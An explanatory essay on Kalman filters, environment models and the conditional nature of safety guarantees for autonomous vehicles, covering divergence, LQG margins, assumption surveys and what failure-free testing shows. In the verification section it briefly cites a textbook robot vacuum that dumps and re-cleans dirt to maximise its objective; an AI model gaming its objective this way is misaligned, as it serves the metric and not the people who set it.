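# Verifying the assumptions in environment models, and why an optimal estimator can still be unsafe

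## Environment models, estimators and conditional guarantees

A machine that acts in the physical world can seldom observe directly the facts its safety depends on. A self-driving vehicle needs to measure the distance to the object ahead, but its range sensor's readings differ from the true distance by an error that varies each time. An *estimator* is a rule that turns such sensor data into an estimate of something not directly known, such as a distance, a position, or an object's class (pedestrian, cyclist, car). To design an estimator, engineers write down an *environment model*, a mathematical description of what the world outside the system contains, how it changes and how the sensors respond to it. Writers on AI safety often call this a "world model", for instance in proposals for "guaranteed safe AI", which would prove an AI system safe relative to such a model.

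Once the environment model is written down, an engineer can determine mathematically which estimator is best. The engineer first chooses a *loss*, a number that measures how bad an error is. For a distance, the usual choice is the square of the error. The *optimal estimator* is the one with the smallest expected loss among those considered, if the environment model is true. A reader can't tell from the word "optimal" alone which estimators were compared or whether the model is true.

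The best-known optimal estimator is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It soon became a critical component in aircraft and spacecraft. Its simplest version tracks a single number.

### The Kalman filter for one distance

Take a vehicle and an obstacle whose distance, x, changes only by small random amounts from one moment to the next. (Where the vehicle's own motion changes the distance by a known amount, the filter adds that amount to its prediction; the example leaves it out.) The environment model has two lines:

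x (now) = x (previous) + w

z = x + v

Here w is the random change in the distance, with variance Q, and v is the sensor's error in the reading z, with variance R. A variance is the average squared deviation from the mean, so its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of the deviation in metres. The process in the upper line is a random walk.

The filter carries two numbers forward: its current estimate of the distance, x̂, and P, the variance that it reports for the error in that estimate. For each new reading it goes through the following cycle, which Welch and Bishop (1995), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, set out for exactly this scalar case:

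1. Predict. The predicted distance x̂⁻ is the previous estimate, and its variance is P⁻ = P + Q, because the distance may have wandered since.
2. Take the residual, r = z − x̂⁻, the difference between the reading and the prediction. Engineers also call it the innovation.
3. Compute the gain, K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R), a number between 0 and 1.
4. Update. The new estimate is x̂ = x̂⁻ + K r, and the new reported variance is P = (1 − K) P⁻.

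As an example of the cycle, suppose the previous estimate is 20 metres with P = 0.75 m², Q is 0.25 m², and the sensor has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, so R = 0.25 m². The prediction is 20 metres with a variance of 1.0 m². The sensor then reads 19 metres, so the residual is −1 metre. The gain is 1.0 / 1.25 = 0.8, so the filter moves the estimate four fifths of the way towards the reading, to 19.2 metres, and reports a variance of 0.2 m². With a much noisier sensor, the gain would be close to 0 and the estimate would hardly move.

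Swarthmore's *The Scalar Kalman Filter* derives the formula for the gain in a short calculation. After the update, the remaining error is (1 − K) times the prediction error, minus K times the sensor's error v. If v averages zero and is uncorrelated with the prediction error, the mean square of the remaining error is (1 − K)² P⁻ + K² R. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives the gain above, and substituting that gain into the expression gives (1 − K) P⁻, the variance that the filter reports. If either assumption about v is false, the true mean squared error contains further terms that the formula for P omits.

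Welch and Bishop simulated 50 readings of a constant voltage, with a true noise of 0.1 volts, and ran the filter on them three times, each with a different assumed variance R. With the correct R, the error variance fell from a rough starting value of 1 to about 0.0002 square volts by the fiftieth reading. With R set 100 times too high, the estimate responded slowly to the readings, and with R set 100 times too low, it jumped after every noisy reading.

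Gustafsson and Hendeby point out in their lecture slides, *Kalman Filter Properties*, that the readings change x̂ but not P, which matters a great deal for safety. The formulas for P⁻, K and P do not contain z, so an engineer can compute every reported variance before the vehicle starts driving. In the example, P settles at about 0.15 m² after a few cycles, and it would settle there even if every reading missed its prediction by ten metres.

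### Two claims of optimality

The filter assumes that the distance changes, and the sensor responds, according to linear equations with known coefficients. It also assumes that the random change in distance and the sensor error each have a mean of zero and a known variance, and that each is *white*, meaning that its values at different moments are uncorrelated. The two must also be uncorrelated with each other and with the error in the starting estimate. A sensor that always reads 30 centimetres too long breaks the zero-mean assumption, and a stray reflection that lasts for several readings breaks whiteness.

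Some of these quantities are easier to know than others. Welch and Bishop note that engineers can usually measure R beforehand by taking sample readings off-line, but that Q is harder to determine because they cannot observe the underlying process directly. A common remedy is to choose a large Q to compensate for a crude model, which works only if the readings are reliable.

Anderson and Moore (1979), in *The Discrete-Time Kalman Filter*, prove from these assumptions alone that the Kalman filter has the smallest error variance among linear filters that correct each prediction by some multiple of the residual. The noise can have any distribution with zero mean and the stated variance. They add that this proof does not establish that the filter is best overall.

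If the noise and the starting error are also *Gaussian* (they follow the bell-shaped normal distribution), the filter's estimate is the exact mean of the distance given all the readings so far, and no estimator, linear or not, has a smaller mean squared error. Together, x̂ and P then describe the entire probability distribution of the distance, so an engineer can calculate the chance of an error of any given size.

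The best linear estimator can be much less accurate than a simple non-linear one. Suppose a sensor measures a constant distance, and each reading is exactly one metre too long or too short, with equal chance. Once the sensor has given readings of both 21 and 19 metres, a non-linear rule that takes their midpoint gives the exact distance. A Kalman filter that starts with no prior information is the best linear estimator here, but it only averages the readings, and its error variance after four of them is still 0.25 square metres.

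Textbooks often conflate the two claims and present the Gaussian assumption as a condition for using the filter. Uhlmann and Julier (2022), in *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter*, collect a dozen such statements from the literature and object that engineers have dropped the filter for worse methods because of them. They are right that the filter does not need Gaussian noise, but their summary, that it minimises mean squared error without any Gaussian assumption, is too broad without the qualifier "among linear estimators". They also argue that almost no real application of any complexity satisfies the assumptions of the Gaussian proof, which requires exact knowledge of the full statistics of every noise source, while the linear version can work with a variance that the engineer has deliberately set too high.

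### What a verification theorem promises

Both optimality claims are conditional, and so are proofs about whole systems. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the general form of a verification theorem: "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." A proved statement of this form is a *conditional guarantee*. For the filter, φ is the list of assumptions above and ψ is the requirement that no linear filter in the class has a smaller error variance.

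Software that checks such statements automatically takes φ as an input. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and answers yes or no, usually with a counterexample when the answer is no. The paper's example of a property is that a moving vehicle keeps a minimum distance from every other object. A "yes" applies only to environments that the environment model allows.

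This is a mild restriction for ordinary software. Researchers have proved the seL4 operating-system kernel correct against a formal specification, and Russell and colleagues observe that such proofs refer to a machine model that is fixed and known. A robot's designers know its surroundings only in part. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a vehicle in rush-hour city traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the variables that a model should contain. Verifiers of hardware and device drivers often handle uncertainty about the environment by modelling more behaviour than it can produce, since a proof that covers all the modelled behaviour also covers the real behaviour. Seshia and colleagues expect that this approach would yield so many spurious counterexamples in traffic that the verification would be useless in practice.

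Russell and colleagues describe two ways a verified system can still go wrong. The assumption φ may be false in the real world, so the system violates ψ even though the proof is correct. Or the system may satisfy ψ but behave in a way nobody wants. For the second case, they use an example from a textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will keep dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. The two failures can also combine, when pursuing ψ does harm only because φ is false.

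### From the model to the vehicle

The theorem remains true even when φ is false, so it is easy to miss what has gone wrong. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), a survey of the assumptions in 104 papers on machines that couple software to physical processes, defines three terms that help clarify this. An *abstract guarantee* is a property of a model together with the material used at design time, such as training data and calibration logs. An *operational guarantee* is a falsifiable statement about a real system in the conditions it meets. An *assumption* is a falsifiable statement about the model, the design material, the real system and its conditions together. In the survey's central formula, the real system satisfies the operational guarantee if the model and its design material satisfy the abstract guarantee and the assumption holds for this pairing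 of model and reality.

In the running example, the model is the pair of equations with their Q and R, and the design material is the log of test readings from which the engineers computed R. The real side is one particular vehicle and its sensor, on a wet road at night. The assumption linking the model to the real side is that this sensor's errors tonight average zero, are uncorrelated from one reading to the next, and have the variance computed from the log. The abstract guarantee is proved permanently, but the operational guarantee holds only while this assumption is true.

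The formula describes what an assumption has to accomplish, but an engineer's written list of assumptions may fall short of that. If the list omits dirt on the sensor, for example, every item on it can be true while the operational guarantee is false.

*Verification* is proof that a system meets a requirement relative to a model. *Validation* is evidence that the model and the requirement fit the real world and the real purpose. Russell and colleagues use the traditional engineering questions, "Did I build the system right?" for verification and "Did I build the right system?" for what they call validity. They doubt that proof could ever replace validation, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check ψ against. Evidence about φ also differs from proof because it comes from measurements, which cover only the conditions in which they were made.

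### Expected error and dangerous error

The Kalman filter's own ψ needs validating too, because a small average error is not quite what a vehicle needs. Suppose engineers have proved that the brakes will keep the minimum distance provided that the distance estimate is never wrong by more than two metres. The braking proof assumes a bound on the error, but the filter's proof only covers the mean squared error. Uhlmann and Julier acknowledge that, without the Gaussian assumption, an engineer cannot use the filter's guarantee to work out how probable it is that the estimate lies within, say, one metre of the truth.

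Suppose every assumption of the linear proof holds and the reported variance is 0.2 m², as in the example. If the errors are also Gaussian, the chance of an error of two metres or more in either direction is about 8 in a million. If only the mean and variance are known, the strongest general bound on that chance is Chebyshev's inequality, which gives 0.2 / 2², or 5 in 100. An error reaches this bound if it is zero 95 times in 100 and otherwise two metres too long or too short with equal chance, since its mean is then zero and its variance exactly 0.2 m².

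A vehicle can slow down if it detects a two-metre error, so safety depends on the probability of an undetected error beyond the bound. The filter's reported variance does not reveal such an error, because it is 0.2 m² whether the estimate is perfect or the obstacle is two metres closer than estimated.

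## How an optimal estimator can be confidently wrong

A dangerous error in an optimal filter can go unnoticed for two reasons. Even if the filter's model is correct, the dangerous situation may be so rare that bad estimates there barely change the average error. The model may also be wrong, in which case the filter still calculates its accuracy as if the model were correct.

### A true model and a rare danger

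Suppose a vehicle follows a car at a gap that varies around its usual length, and every part of the following model is true. Let x be the number of metres by which the gap is currently shorter than usual. Engineers know from long records that x has a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. This distribution is the *prior*, which describes what is known about x before the sensor takes a reading. The sensor's reading is z = x + v, where v is normally distributed noise, also with a standard deviation of 1 metre.

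In the notation of the Kalman cycle, the prediction is 0 and P⁻ and R are both 1 m², so the gain is 0.5 and the optimal estimate is half the reading. The reported variance is 0.5 m², so the 95% interval for x extends 1.39 metres (1.96 times the square root of 0.5) on either side of the estimate.

Now suppose the car in front has braked and the gap is 4 metres short. A shortfall of 4 metres or more occurs about 3 times in 100,000. The sensor reads 4 metres on average, so the estimate averages 2 metres, half the real shortfall. The interval reaches the truth only if the estimate is at least 2.61 metres, which requires the sensor to read at least 1.23 metres too high. The chance of that is about 11%. The same calculation for other values of x gives the following:

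| True shortfall (m) | Average estimate (m) | Chance that the 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 96% |
| 2 | 1 | 78% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 41% |
| 4 | 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.3% |

The chance is exactly 95% when averaged over the prior, and it is also 95% for any particular reading. When the sensor reads 4 metres, for example, the true shortfall lies within 1.39 metres of 2 metres 95% of the time, because large readings come more often from noise than from large shortfalls. But neither figure is a guarantee for a car that really is 4 metres too close, which is what a passenger in that car needs.

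*State Conditional Filtering* (Carè, Campi and Weyer, 2021) illustrates the difference with a bet. A player names a 99% region for the state, wins an amount v if the state lies inside it and pays 99 times v if it doesn't. The bet is fair if v is constant. But if the dealer makes v large for extreme states and zero for the rest, a player who uses the Kalman filter's region loses nearly every bet in which v isn't zero.

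A designer who knows in advance which states are dangerous can choose a loss that accounts for the danger. If an error at x = 4 does more harm than an error at x = 0, the loss should weight it more heavily, and the optimal estimate will change. But Carè and colleagues point out that designers often don't know in advance which states are dangerous. When several vehicles each estimate their own position, for example, a position is dangerous only in combination with the positions of the others.

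### Coverage for every state

Their alternative is a *state-conditional filter*, which corrects the output of an ordinary Kalman filter. It produces a region that contains the true state with a chosen probability, say 95%, whatever that state is.

Let Γ be the variance of the state before any readings, and P the Kalman filter's reported variance. For a given true state x, the Kalman estimate averages (1 − P/Γ) x, so it is biased towards the prior mean of zero. The state-conditional filter divides the estimate by (1 − P/Γ) to remove this bias, and divides the variance by the same factor. In the example, P is 0.5 and Γ is 1, so the factor is 0.5. The Kalman estimate is half the reading, so dividing it by 0.5 gives the reading itself, and the variance becomes 1 m². The new interval is the reading plus or minus 1.96 metres, and contains the truth 95% of the time in every row of the table.

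The interval becomes 41% wider and the mean squared error doubles, because the filter no longer uses the prior to suppress noise. Carè and colleagues prove that this region is the smallest with the property among those computed from a linear summary of the readings that has as many numbers as the state. Both increases shrink as the sensors improve, because P becomes small compared with Γ and the factor approaches 1.

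The researchers tested the method on two simulated robots that return to base along parallel paths 2 units apart and collide if they come within 0.2 units of each other. Collisions are so rare in this model that the researchers generated 10,000 of them by running it backwards from a collision at step 40. At that step, the Kalman filter's 95% region for one robot's state never contained the true state, while the state-conditional region contained it 9,498 times. In a separate test, a central unit issued a warning at step 36 if the predicted regions for the two robots came within the collision distance. It warned in 2 of the 10,000 runs with the Kalman predictor and in all of them with the state-conditional predictor. Since every run ended in a collision, the experiment measures missed warnings but not false ones.

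Even when the model is true, the property is limited because it concerns the present state regardless of how that state came about. For the random walk of the previous section, Γ grows without limit, so the correction soon vanishes and the two filters agree. But if the obstacle in that example jumps 2 metres closer between two readings, a rare event under its model, the settled filter's next estimate is 0.76 metres too long on average, nearly twice the standard deviation it reports.

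The guarantee also depends on the noise model. If the sensor in the car-following example always reads 2 metres too high, the state-conditional interval contains the true value only 48% of the time.

### A sensor with a constant bias

To see what such a bias does over time, return to the obstacle whose distance follows a random walk. Let Q be 0.01 m² and R be 1 m², so the distance typically changes by 10 centimetres between readings and the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre. Hagar (1973), in *Model Error Compensation Techniques for Linear Filtering*, derives the predicted variance at which such a filter settles:

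P⁻ = (Q + √(Q² + 4QR)) / 2

This gives P⁻ = 0.105 m². The gain P⁻ / (P⁻ + R) is then 0.095, and the reported variance is 0.095 m², a standard deviation of 0.31 metres. If the model is correct, the actual errors also have this standard deviation.

Then the sensor's mounting shifts, and every reading is 2 metres too long. The model has no term for this bias. Each update moves the estimate 9.5% of the way towards the biased reading, so after n readings the average error is 2 × (1 − 0.905ⁿ) metres. The error is 0.19 metres after the first reading, 1.26 metres after 10 and 1.90 metres after 30. The vehicle then estimates that the obstacle is almost 2 metres further away than it is, but the reported standard deviation is still 0.31 metres.

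The braking proof in the previous section required an estimate that is never wrong by more than 2 metres. After 30 biased readings, the estimate is off by more than that 37% of the time. A risk calculation that used the filter's own output and assumed Gaussian errors would give a probability of about one in ten billion.

The estimate goes wrong because the model allows a residual to come only from a change in distance or an independent random sensor error. Independent errors would average out over 30 readings, but a persistent offset doesn't, so the update formula attributes it to a real change in distance. More readings only bring the estimate closer to the wrong value. As they do, the average residual shrinks from 2 metres to about 0.1 metres, which makes the bias harder to detect from the residuals.

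The reported deviation stays the same because P does not depend on the readings, as the previous section showed. This is correct under the model's assumptions, because a surprising reading is evidence about where the obstacle is, but not about how accurate the filter is.

Under a false model, the expected estimate converges to what LaMountain (2024), in *Effects of Model Misspecification and Uncertainty on the Performance of Estimators*, calls a "pseudotrue" state, which here lies 2 metres beyond the real obstacle. If engineers know exactly how reality differs from the model, they can calculate the resulting error, as in this example. Kurt (2026), in *Performance metrics and bounds for Kalman filters with unknown or misspecified models*, derives exact formulas for a filter's actual mean squared error when its measurement model is wrong and the object follows a known path. The formulas require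 that path and the true measurement model, so they suit benchmark tests with reference data but can't correct P on the road.

### Filter divergence

Engineers encountered this problem in spacecraft navigation within a few years of Kalman's paper. They called it *divergence*, meaning that the actual error grows far beyond the error the filter reports. Hagar's literature survey lists several groups that derived equations for how much accuracy is lost when the model of the motion is wrong, including Schlee and colleagues, who wrote about divergence in 1967. *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, a technical report from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, compares the actual and computed variances of filters that assume, for example, the wrong standard deviation for the process noise (the random change w).

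The worst cases come from filters that assume no process noise. Suppose a filter assumes the obstacle's distance is constant, so Q is zero, and starts with no prior information. Its estimate is then the average of all the readings, and its reported variance is R divided by the number of readings. If R is 1 square metre and the obstacle is in fact approaching by 10 centimetres between readings, the estimate after 100 readings is 4.95 metres too long on average, while the reported standard deviation is 10 centimetres.

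Hagar works through a similar case in orbit, where one spacecraft approaches another. A Doppler radar measures the closing speed, which the filter assumes is constant. Orbital mechanics makes the true speed change faster and faster, except on an approach exactly along the local horizontal. The model has no process noise, so the gain falls towards zero and new readings have almost no effect. The error keeps growing while the computed variance goes to zero.

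The common remedy is to set Q deliberately large, which keeps the gain above zero. With Q at 0.01 m², the filter that tracks the approaching obstacle settles at an average error of 0.95 metres instead of falling further and further behind. This is a large improvement, but the error is still three times the reported standard deviation. If the obstacle accelerates steadily towards the vehicle, the error again grows without limit. Hagar reaches the same conclusion for the spacecraft, where added process noise "merely delays divergence" because the model's error is unbounded.

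*Divergence of the Kalman filter* (Fitzgerald, 1971) shows more generally that the mean squared error may grow without limit, and that assuming a larger process noise may or may not fix this. It demonstrates both "true" and "apparent" divergence with a filter that estimates a single number. As these terms are usually used, the error grows without limit in true divergence, while in apparent divergence it levels off far above the error the filter computes. The biased range sensor is a case of apparent divergence.

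A theorem by Andrew Jazwinski, which Hagar quotes, justifies the common practice of choosing cautious variances. If the starting variance, Q and R in the filter are all at least as large as the true ones, the reported variance is never smaller than the true error variance. But the theorem holds only if the rest of the model is right. Suppose an engineer tries to allow for the 2-metre bias by adding its square to R, which raises R to 5 m². The formula treats the extra 4 m² as noise that averages out, so the reported standard deviation rises to only 0.47 metres. The estimate still ends up 2 metres off, but takes longer to get there.

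### Optimal controllers without a stability margin

A false model can do more harm when a controller acts on the estimate, because the machine's response then affects the next estimate. A *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) controller feeds the Kalman filter's estimate into a control rule that minimises an expected cost, which is quadratic in the deviations from the target and in the control effort. If the linear model and the assumption of Gaussian noise are correct, no other controller has a lower expected cost.

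Engineers use *margins* to measure how much model error a controller tolerates. The gain margin is the factor by which the actuator's real strength can differ from its modelled strength before the system becomes unstable. The phase margin is the equivalent limit for delays, expressed as an angle. *Control System Design*, a set of lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, gives the classical result for a controller that measures the whole state directly and needs no filter. Such a controller tolerates any actuator strength from half the modelled value upwards and has a phase margin of 60 degrees.

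*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows with a counterexample that an LQG regulator, which uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state, has no guaranteed stability margins.

His example has two state variables, one actuator and one sensor. Let q be the weight of deviations in the cost and σ the intensity of the process noise. The note *doyle counterexample* gives the upper gain margin as 1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). With q = σ = 1, this is 1.06, so the optimal system becomes unstable if the actuator responds just over 6% more strongly than the model assumes. The filter predicts the effect of each command from the modelled strength, so its estimates are wrong, and the controller acts on them.

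A larger σ shrinks the margin further, to about 2 parts in 10 million at σ = 10¹². Adding process noise, the usual treatment for a diverging filter, can therefore remove what little tolerance a controller had. But the effect depends on how the noise enters the model. The same note shows that when the process noise is described differently, raising its intensity by the same amount increases the upper margin from 1.08 to 167. LQG controllers can therefore be robust, but their optimality is not evidence of robustness, so a designer has to calculate the margins for each one.

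### True noise values can be the wrong settings

*The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter* (Greenberg, Mannor and Yannay, 2021) shows that getting the noise variances right can be a mistake when other parts of the model are wrong.

The experiments simulated a Doppler radar tracking moving targets in five scenarios of increasing realism, and tested four variants of the Kalman filter in each. Two methods set Q and R for every filter, using 1,500 targets whose true paths were known. The standard method sets them to the noise variances measured in these data. The proposed alternative adjusts them step by step to minimize the filter's squared error on the same data. On 1,000 new targets, the adjusted settings gave the smaller error in all 20 combinations of scenario and filter.

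The gains varied widely. One filter's error fell by 44% in the simplest scenario, from 151.7 to 84.2, while some gains in other scenarios were well under 1%. The simplest scenario violates only one assumption. The Doppler signal measures the target's speed along the line of sight, so the coefficients that link it to the state depend on the target's unknown position. The filter has to use approximate coefficients, which adds an error to the Doppler signal on top of its noise. In response, the adjustment raised the variance assigned to that signal above its true value.

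More accurate noise measurements would not have helped. In a scenario with targets at constant speed, Greenberg and colleagues gave one filter the radar's true noise variance. Its error was 102.3, the same as with the measured variance. The adjusted settings reduced the error to 89.2.

This method needs data with known true states, and it again minimises an average, so a rare dangerous state has little effect on the result unless the data contain many examples of it. It also makes P less meaningful since, as Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge, the adjusted Q and R no longer represent the physical noise. Once a filter has settled, multiplying both Q and R by 100 leaves the gain and the estimates unchanged but makes the reported standard deviation 10 times larger. A procedure based only on the error of the estimates can't distinguish between these two settings, so it can make the filter more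 accurate without bringing the reported standard deviation any closer to the actual error.

### What optimality is a benchmark of

Control engineers can reasonably reply that you can learn something from a model's optimum without believing the model. Bernhardsson and Åström say one attraction of LQG design is that it gives an "absolute scale of merit" and shows the limits of performance.

The limit is the smallest expected loss that any estimator in the class can achieve under the model's assumptions. It is most useful for ruling out designs before anything is built. With Q at 0.01 m² and R at 1 m², no linear filter in the class has a long-run error standard deviation below 0.31 metres, and if the noise is Gaussian, no estimator does. If the vehicle needs 0.2 metres, better software won't provide it under these assumptions. Solving the equations for R shows that the standard deviation of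 the sensor's noise would have to fall from 1 metre to 0.45 metres.

The optimum is also a useful benchmark for other estimators if the model describes the test. If it doesn't, a standard Kalman filter may be a weak baseline. Greenberg and colleagues compared one with a neural network on the radar problem. The network was clearly more accurate, but its advantage disappeared once they tuned the filter's Q and R on the same data. *Optimization or Architecture* (2023), a follow-up study, concludes that many published comparisons of this kind don't establish whether the network won because of its design or only because its parameters had been optimised.

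However, the braking proof requires an upper bound on the actual error on the road, whereas the optimum is a lower bound on the expected error in the model.

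## Listing the assumptions and testing them before deployment

An upper bound on the actual error requires assumptions about the vehicle's sensor, its brakes and the roads it will use. Engineers can test these assumptions only if someone has written them down, but researchers who publish proofs often write little about sensors.

### What published guarantees assume

Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 concern verification, 36 control, and 25 runtime assurance (methods that check or correct a system while it runs). They marked every claimed guarantee and every condition for one, whether or not the text used the word "assume", which gave them 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They reworded each assumption as a statement that could turn out false, tried to write it in symbols, and gave it one or more of 14 tags, grouped into four categories. They discarded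 statements that no observation could contradict, such as the assumption that the environment behaves reasonably.

Some assumptions have several tags, so the shares below are of 637 tags in total:

| Category | What the assumptions concern | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | The form of the mathematical model, its fit to the real machine, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Other road users, human behaviour, faults, borrowed tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
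| Physical | Physics, limits of the actuators, timing, starting conditions | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensors and perception | 8.5% |

Safety is the most common guarantee in the survey, at 27%. Perception assumptions make up a smaller share of the conditions for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees, even though missing an obstacle is an obvious way for a vehicle to crash. Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted. They contrast these with a paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay, which proves safety under the explicit assumption that only a limited number of readings go missing in any window of a given length.

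Most papers that use a neural network treat it as a generic mathematical function and state nothing specific to it. Uncertainty often appears only as a fixed bound, so a reader can't tell whether "within two metres" means always or nearly always.

The survey ends with four recommendations for researchers who publish guarantees:

- State whether the guarantee depends on where the system starts. If it does, describe the permitted starting states and how the result changes with the size of that set.
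- State what the guarantee requires of the sensors, such as limits on noise, delay and missing readings, and show how the result changes if these limits are tighter or looser.
- Give numbers for any neural network, such as a limit on how much its output can change when its input changes slightly.
- Name each source of randomness, and keep the risk from unlucky data collection apart from the risk in operation.

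For the last of these they suggest a standard form:

Pr over data collection [ Pr over operation (guarantee holds) ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

For example, if the engineers set α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 and repeated their whole data collection many times, at least 95% of the repetitions would produce a system that meets its guarantee in at least 99.9% of its runs.

The percentages are only rough evidence of what researchers neglect. Li and colleagues tagged the passages by hand, and they warn that some assumptions about sensors may have been counted under the broadest modelling tag. They also point out that page limits may explain some of the gaps, so the engineers of a deployed vehicle may have a longer list of assumptions than the one in the published paper. They counted the assumptions but did not examine whether any of them is true.

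### Deriving the list from the vehicle

Engineers who write a list from memory will include only what occurs to them. Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, proposes deriving it from the system itself, by working out what the surroundings must be like for this controller, with these sensors, to meet its requirement. The method is meant for cases where the designers don't know how the surroundings behave, or even what they contain. It proceeds roughly as follows:

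1. Write down the real requirement, for instance that the distance to every object always stays above zero.
2. Replace it with a requirement that the vehicle can check, which covers only the objects its sensors detect and only the next few seconds. This is legitimate only if meeting the new requirement guarantees the original one over that time.
3. Fix what the vehicle will do in response to each possible reading.
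4. Look for the weakest condition on the surroundings under which this behaviour meets the requirement. A weaker condition is true in more situations, so the guarantee covers more of them.
5. Make sure that the vehicle can evaluate the condition quickly from its own readings, and that a violation shows up early enough for it to react.

In Seshia's example, an autonomous car drives at 20 m/s past a line of slow cars in the next lane, any of which might pull out. Its braking distance is 40 metres, and he allows 2 seconds for the stop. The lanes are 3 metres wide and the cars at most 2 metres, which leaves a sideways gap of 1 metre. He derives two conditions from these figures. The nearest car, A, must move sideways at less than 1 m/s, and the next one, B, at less than 0.5 m/s. The others are beyond the braking distance, so he needs no condition on them. The autonomous car can measure both speeds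 with its laser scanner and re-check them every few milliseconds.

This example contains an error. It uses two seconds, which is how long the car takes to cover 40 metres at a constant 20 m/s. If the car brakes evenly to a stop over that distance, it takes 4 seconds, and the limit for car B drops to 0.25 m/s. A derived assumption is only as good as the vehicle description used to derive it, so that description needs checking too.

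The fifth step can also conflict with the fourth. A car may start to swerve just after a check, and by the next check it may be too late to stop. Assuming a lower speed limit would give an earlier warning, but that is a stronger assumption, and ordinary drivers will violate it more often. Seshia and colleagues accept that engineers may have to use a stronger assumption than the requirement needs so that the vehicle can monitor it.

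For small problems, an algorithm can derive the assumptions. Seshia describes one that treats the surroundings as an opponent and builds a graph of every way the opponent can force a violation. It then looks for a set of moves whose removal cuts every route to a violation at least T steps in advance. The assumption is that the surroundings never make those moves. He demonstrates the algorithm on a road divided into numbered cells, where car A must keep car B in sight and car C can block the view. With T = 1, it returned the assumption that B and C never make any of three joint moves from their starting positions. If B and C are about to make one of those moves, A hands control to its human driver.

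Seshia says the algorithm is hard to scale to large problems and needs a road that can sensibly be divided into cells. Its sensor model is also highly simplified. He expects realistic sensor models to be easier to build than models of the surroundings, because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments. The method depends heavily on realistic sensor models, since the requirement in the second step does not cover objects that the sensors miss. In the lane-change example, he avoids this problem by assuming a perfect scanner that covers the whole scene.

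### A list for the range-finding vehicle

A short list of assumptions for the vehicle that estimates its distance to an obstacle with a Kalman filter might look like the one below. The sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, as in the first example of the filter, and the other limits are illustrative.

| Assumption | Test before deployment |
|---|---|
| The sensor's error averages zero to within 5 cm, at every distance up to 100 m | Compare readings with surveyed distances, separately for dry, wet and dark roads |
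| The variance of the error is at most 0.25 m² | Use the same log |
| Errors in successive readings are uncorrelated | Use the same log |
| At most 1 of any 10 consecutive readings goes missing | Count the gaps in logs from the road |
| The sensor detects every object that the vehicle must stop for | Try many objects (but nobody can try the ones they haven't thought of) |
| The filter's starting estimate has the error variance that the filter assumes | Compare starting estimates with surveyed distances over many start-ups |
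| Apart from the vehicle's own motion, changes in distance between readings average zero and have a variance of at most 0.25 m² | Track obstacles with a more accurate instrument |
| Full braking slows the vehicle by at least 5 m/s² | Brake on the worst permitted surface |
| The vehicle drives at no more than 20 m/s and never on ice | None: the operator has to enforce this |
| Future conditions resemble those of the tests | None before deployment |

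Half of these assumptions concern the sensor, the subject that made up less than a tenth of the tags in the survey.

Engineers can't use a log to prove that the error averages exactly zero, but they can use it to estimate how large the average could be. With 10,000 independent readings, they know the average to within about 1 centimetre at 95% confidence, which is precise enough to check the 5-centimetre limit on the list. But if each error retains 99% of the previous one, the same log is equivalent to only about 50 independent readings, and the uncertainty grows to 14 centimetres. The engineers should therefore test the assumption about correlation first, because the test of the average depends on it.

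### How much a failure-free test shows

Other assumptions on the list, such as the one about detecting every object, either hold or fail on each occasion. Suppose one fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n failure-free trials, the engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. If the sensor detects all of 1,000 objects drawn at random from those present where it will be used, it may still miss up to 3 in every 1,000.

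The same reasoning applies to failures per hour. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer needs about three billion hours without one. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles driving day and night would take 34 years, and after any change to the software, the earlier hours might no longer count as evidence. One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of hours driven, so the fleet would then need 54 years in total.

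*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses a driving example to illustrate what testing can establish. According to the paper, if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without the test driver intervening, its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles in the same operating domain. That "probably" is weak, because a vehicle that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. The 95% bound described above is three failures per million miles, or one in about 333,000, and lowering it to one in a million would take three million failure-free miles.

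Dalrymple and colleagues add the more serious caveat that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them, and the safety assessment may no longer hold. The formula assumes that every future mile has the same chance of failure as the test miles. Collecting more test miles shrinks 3/n but does not support that assumption, and if traffic changes during the test, the oldest miles may be the least relevant.

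### Testing only what the guarantee uses

An assumption about a whole probability distribution, such as that the sensor's errors are Gaussian, is harder to test because no finite set of readings can establish it. If the errors could take only a trillion different values, all picked at random from a Gaussian, they would still look Gaussian in any log short enough to contain no repeats.

The engineers may not need to establish it, though. The proof that the Kalman filter is the best linear filter uses only averages, variances and correlations, and the assumptions listed above concern only these. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) turned this idea into a general method, now called *testable learning*.

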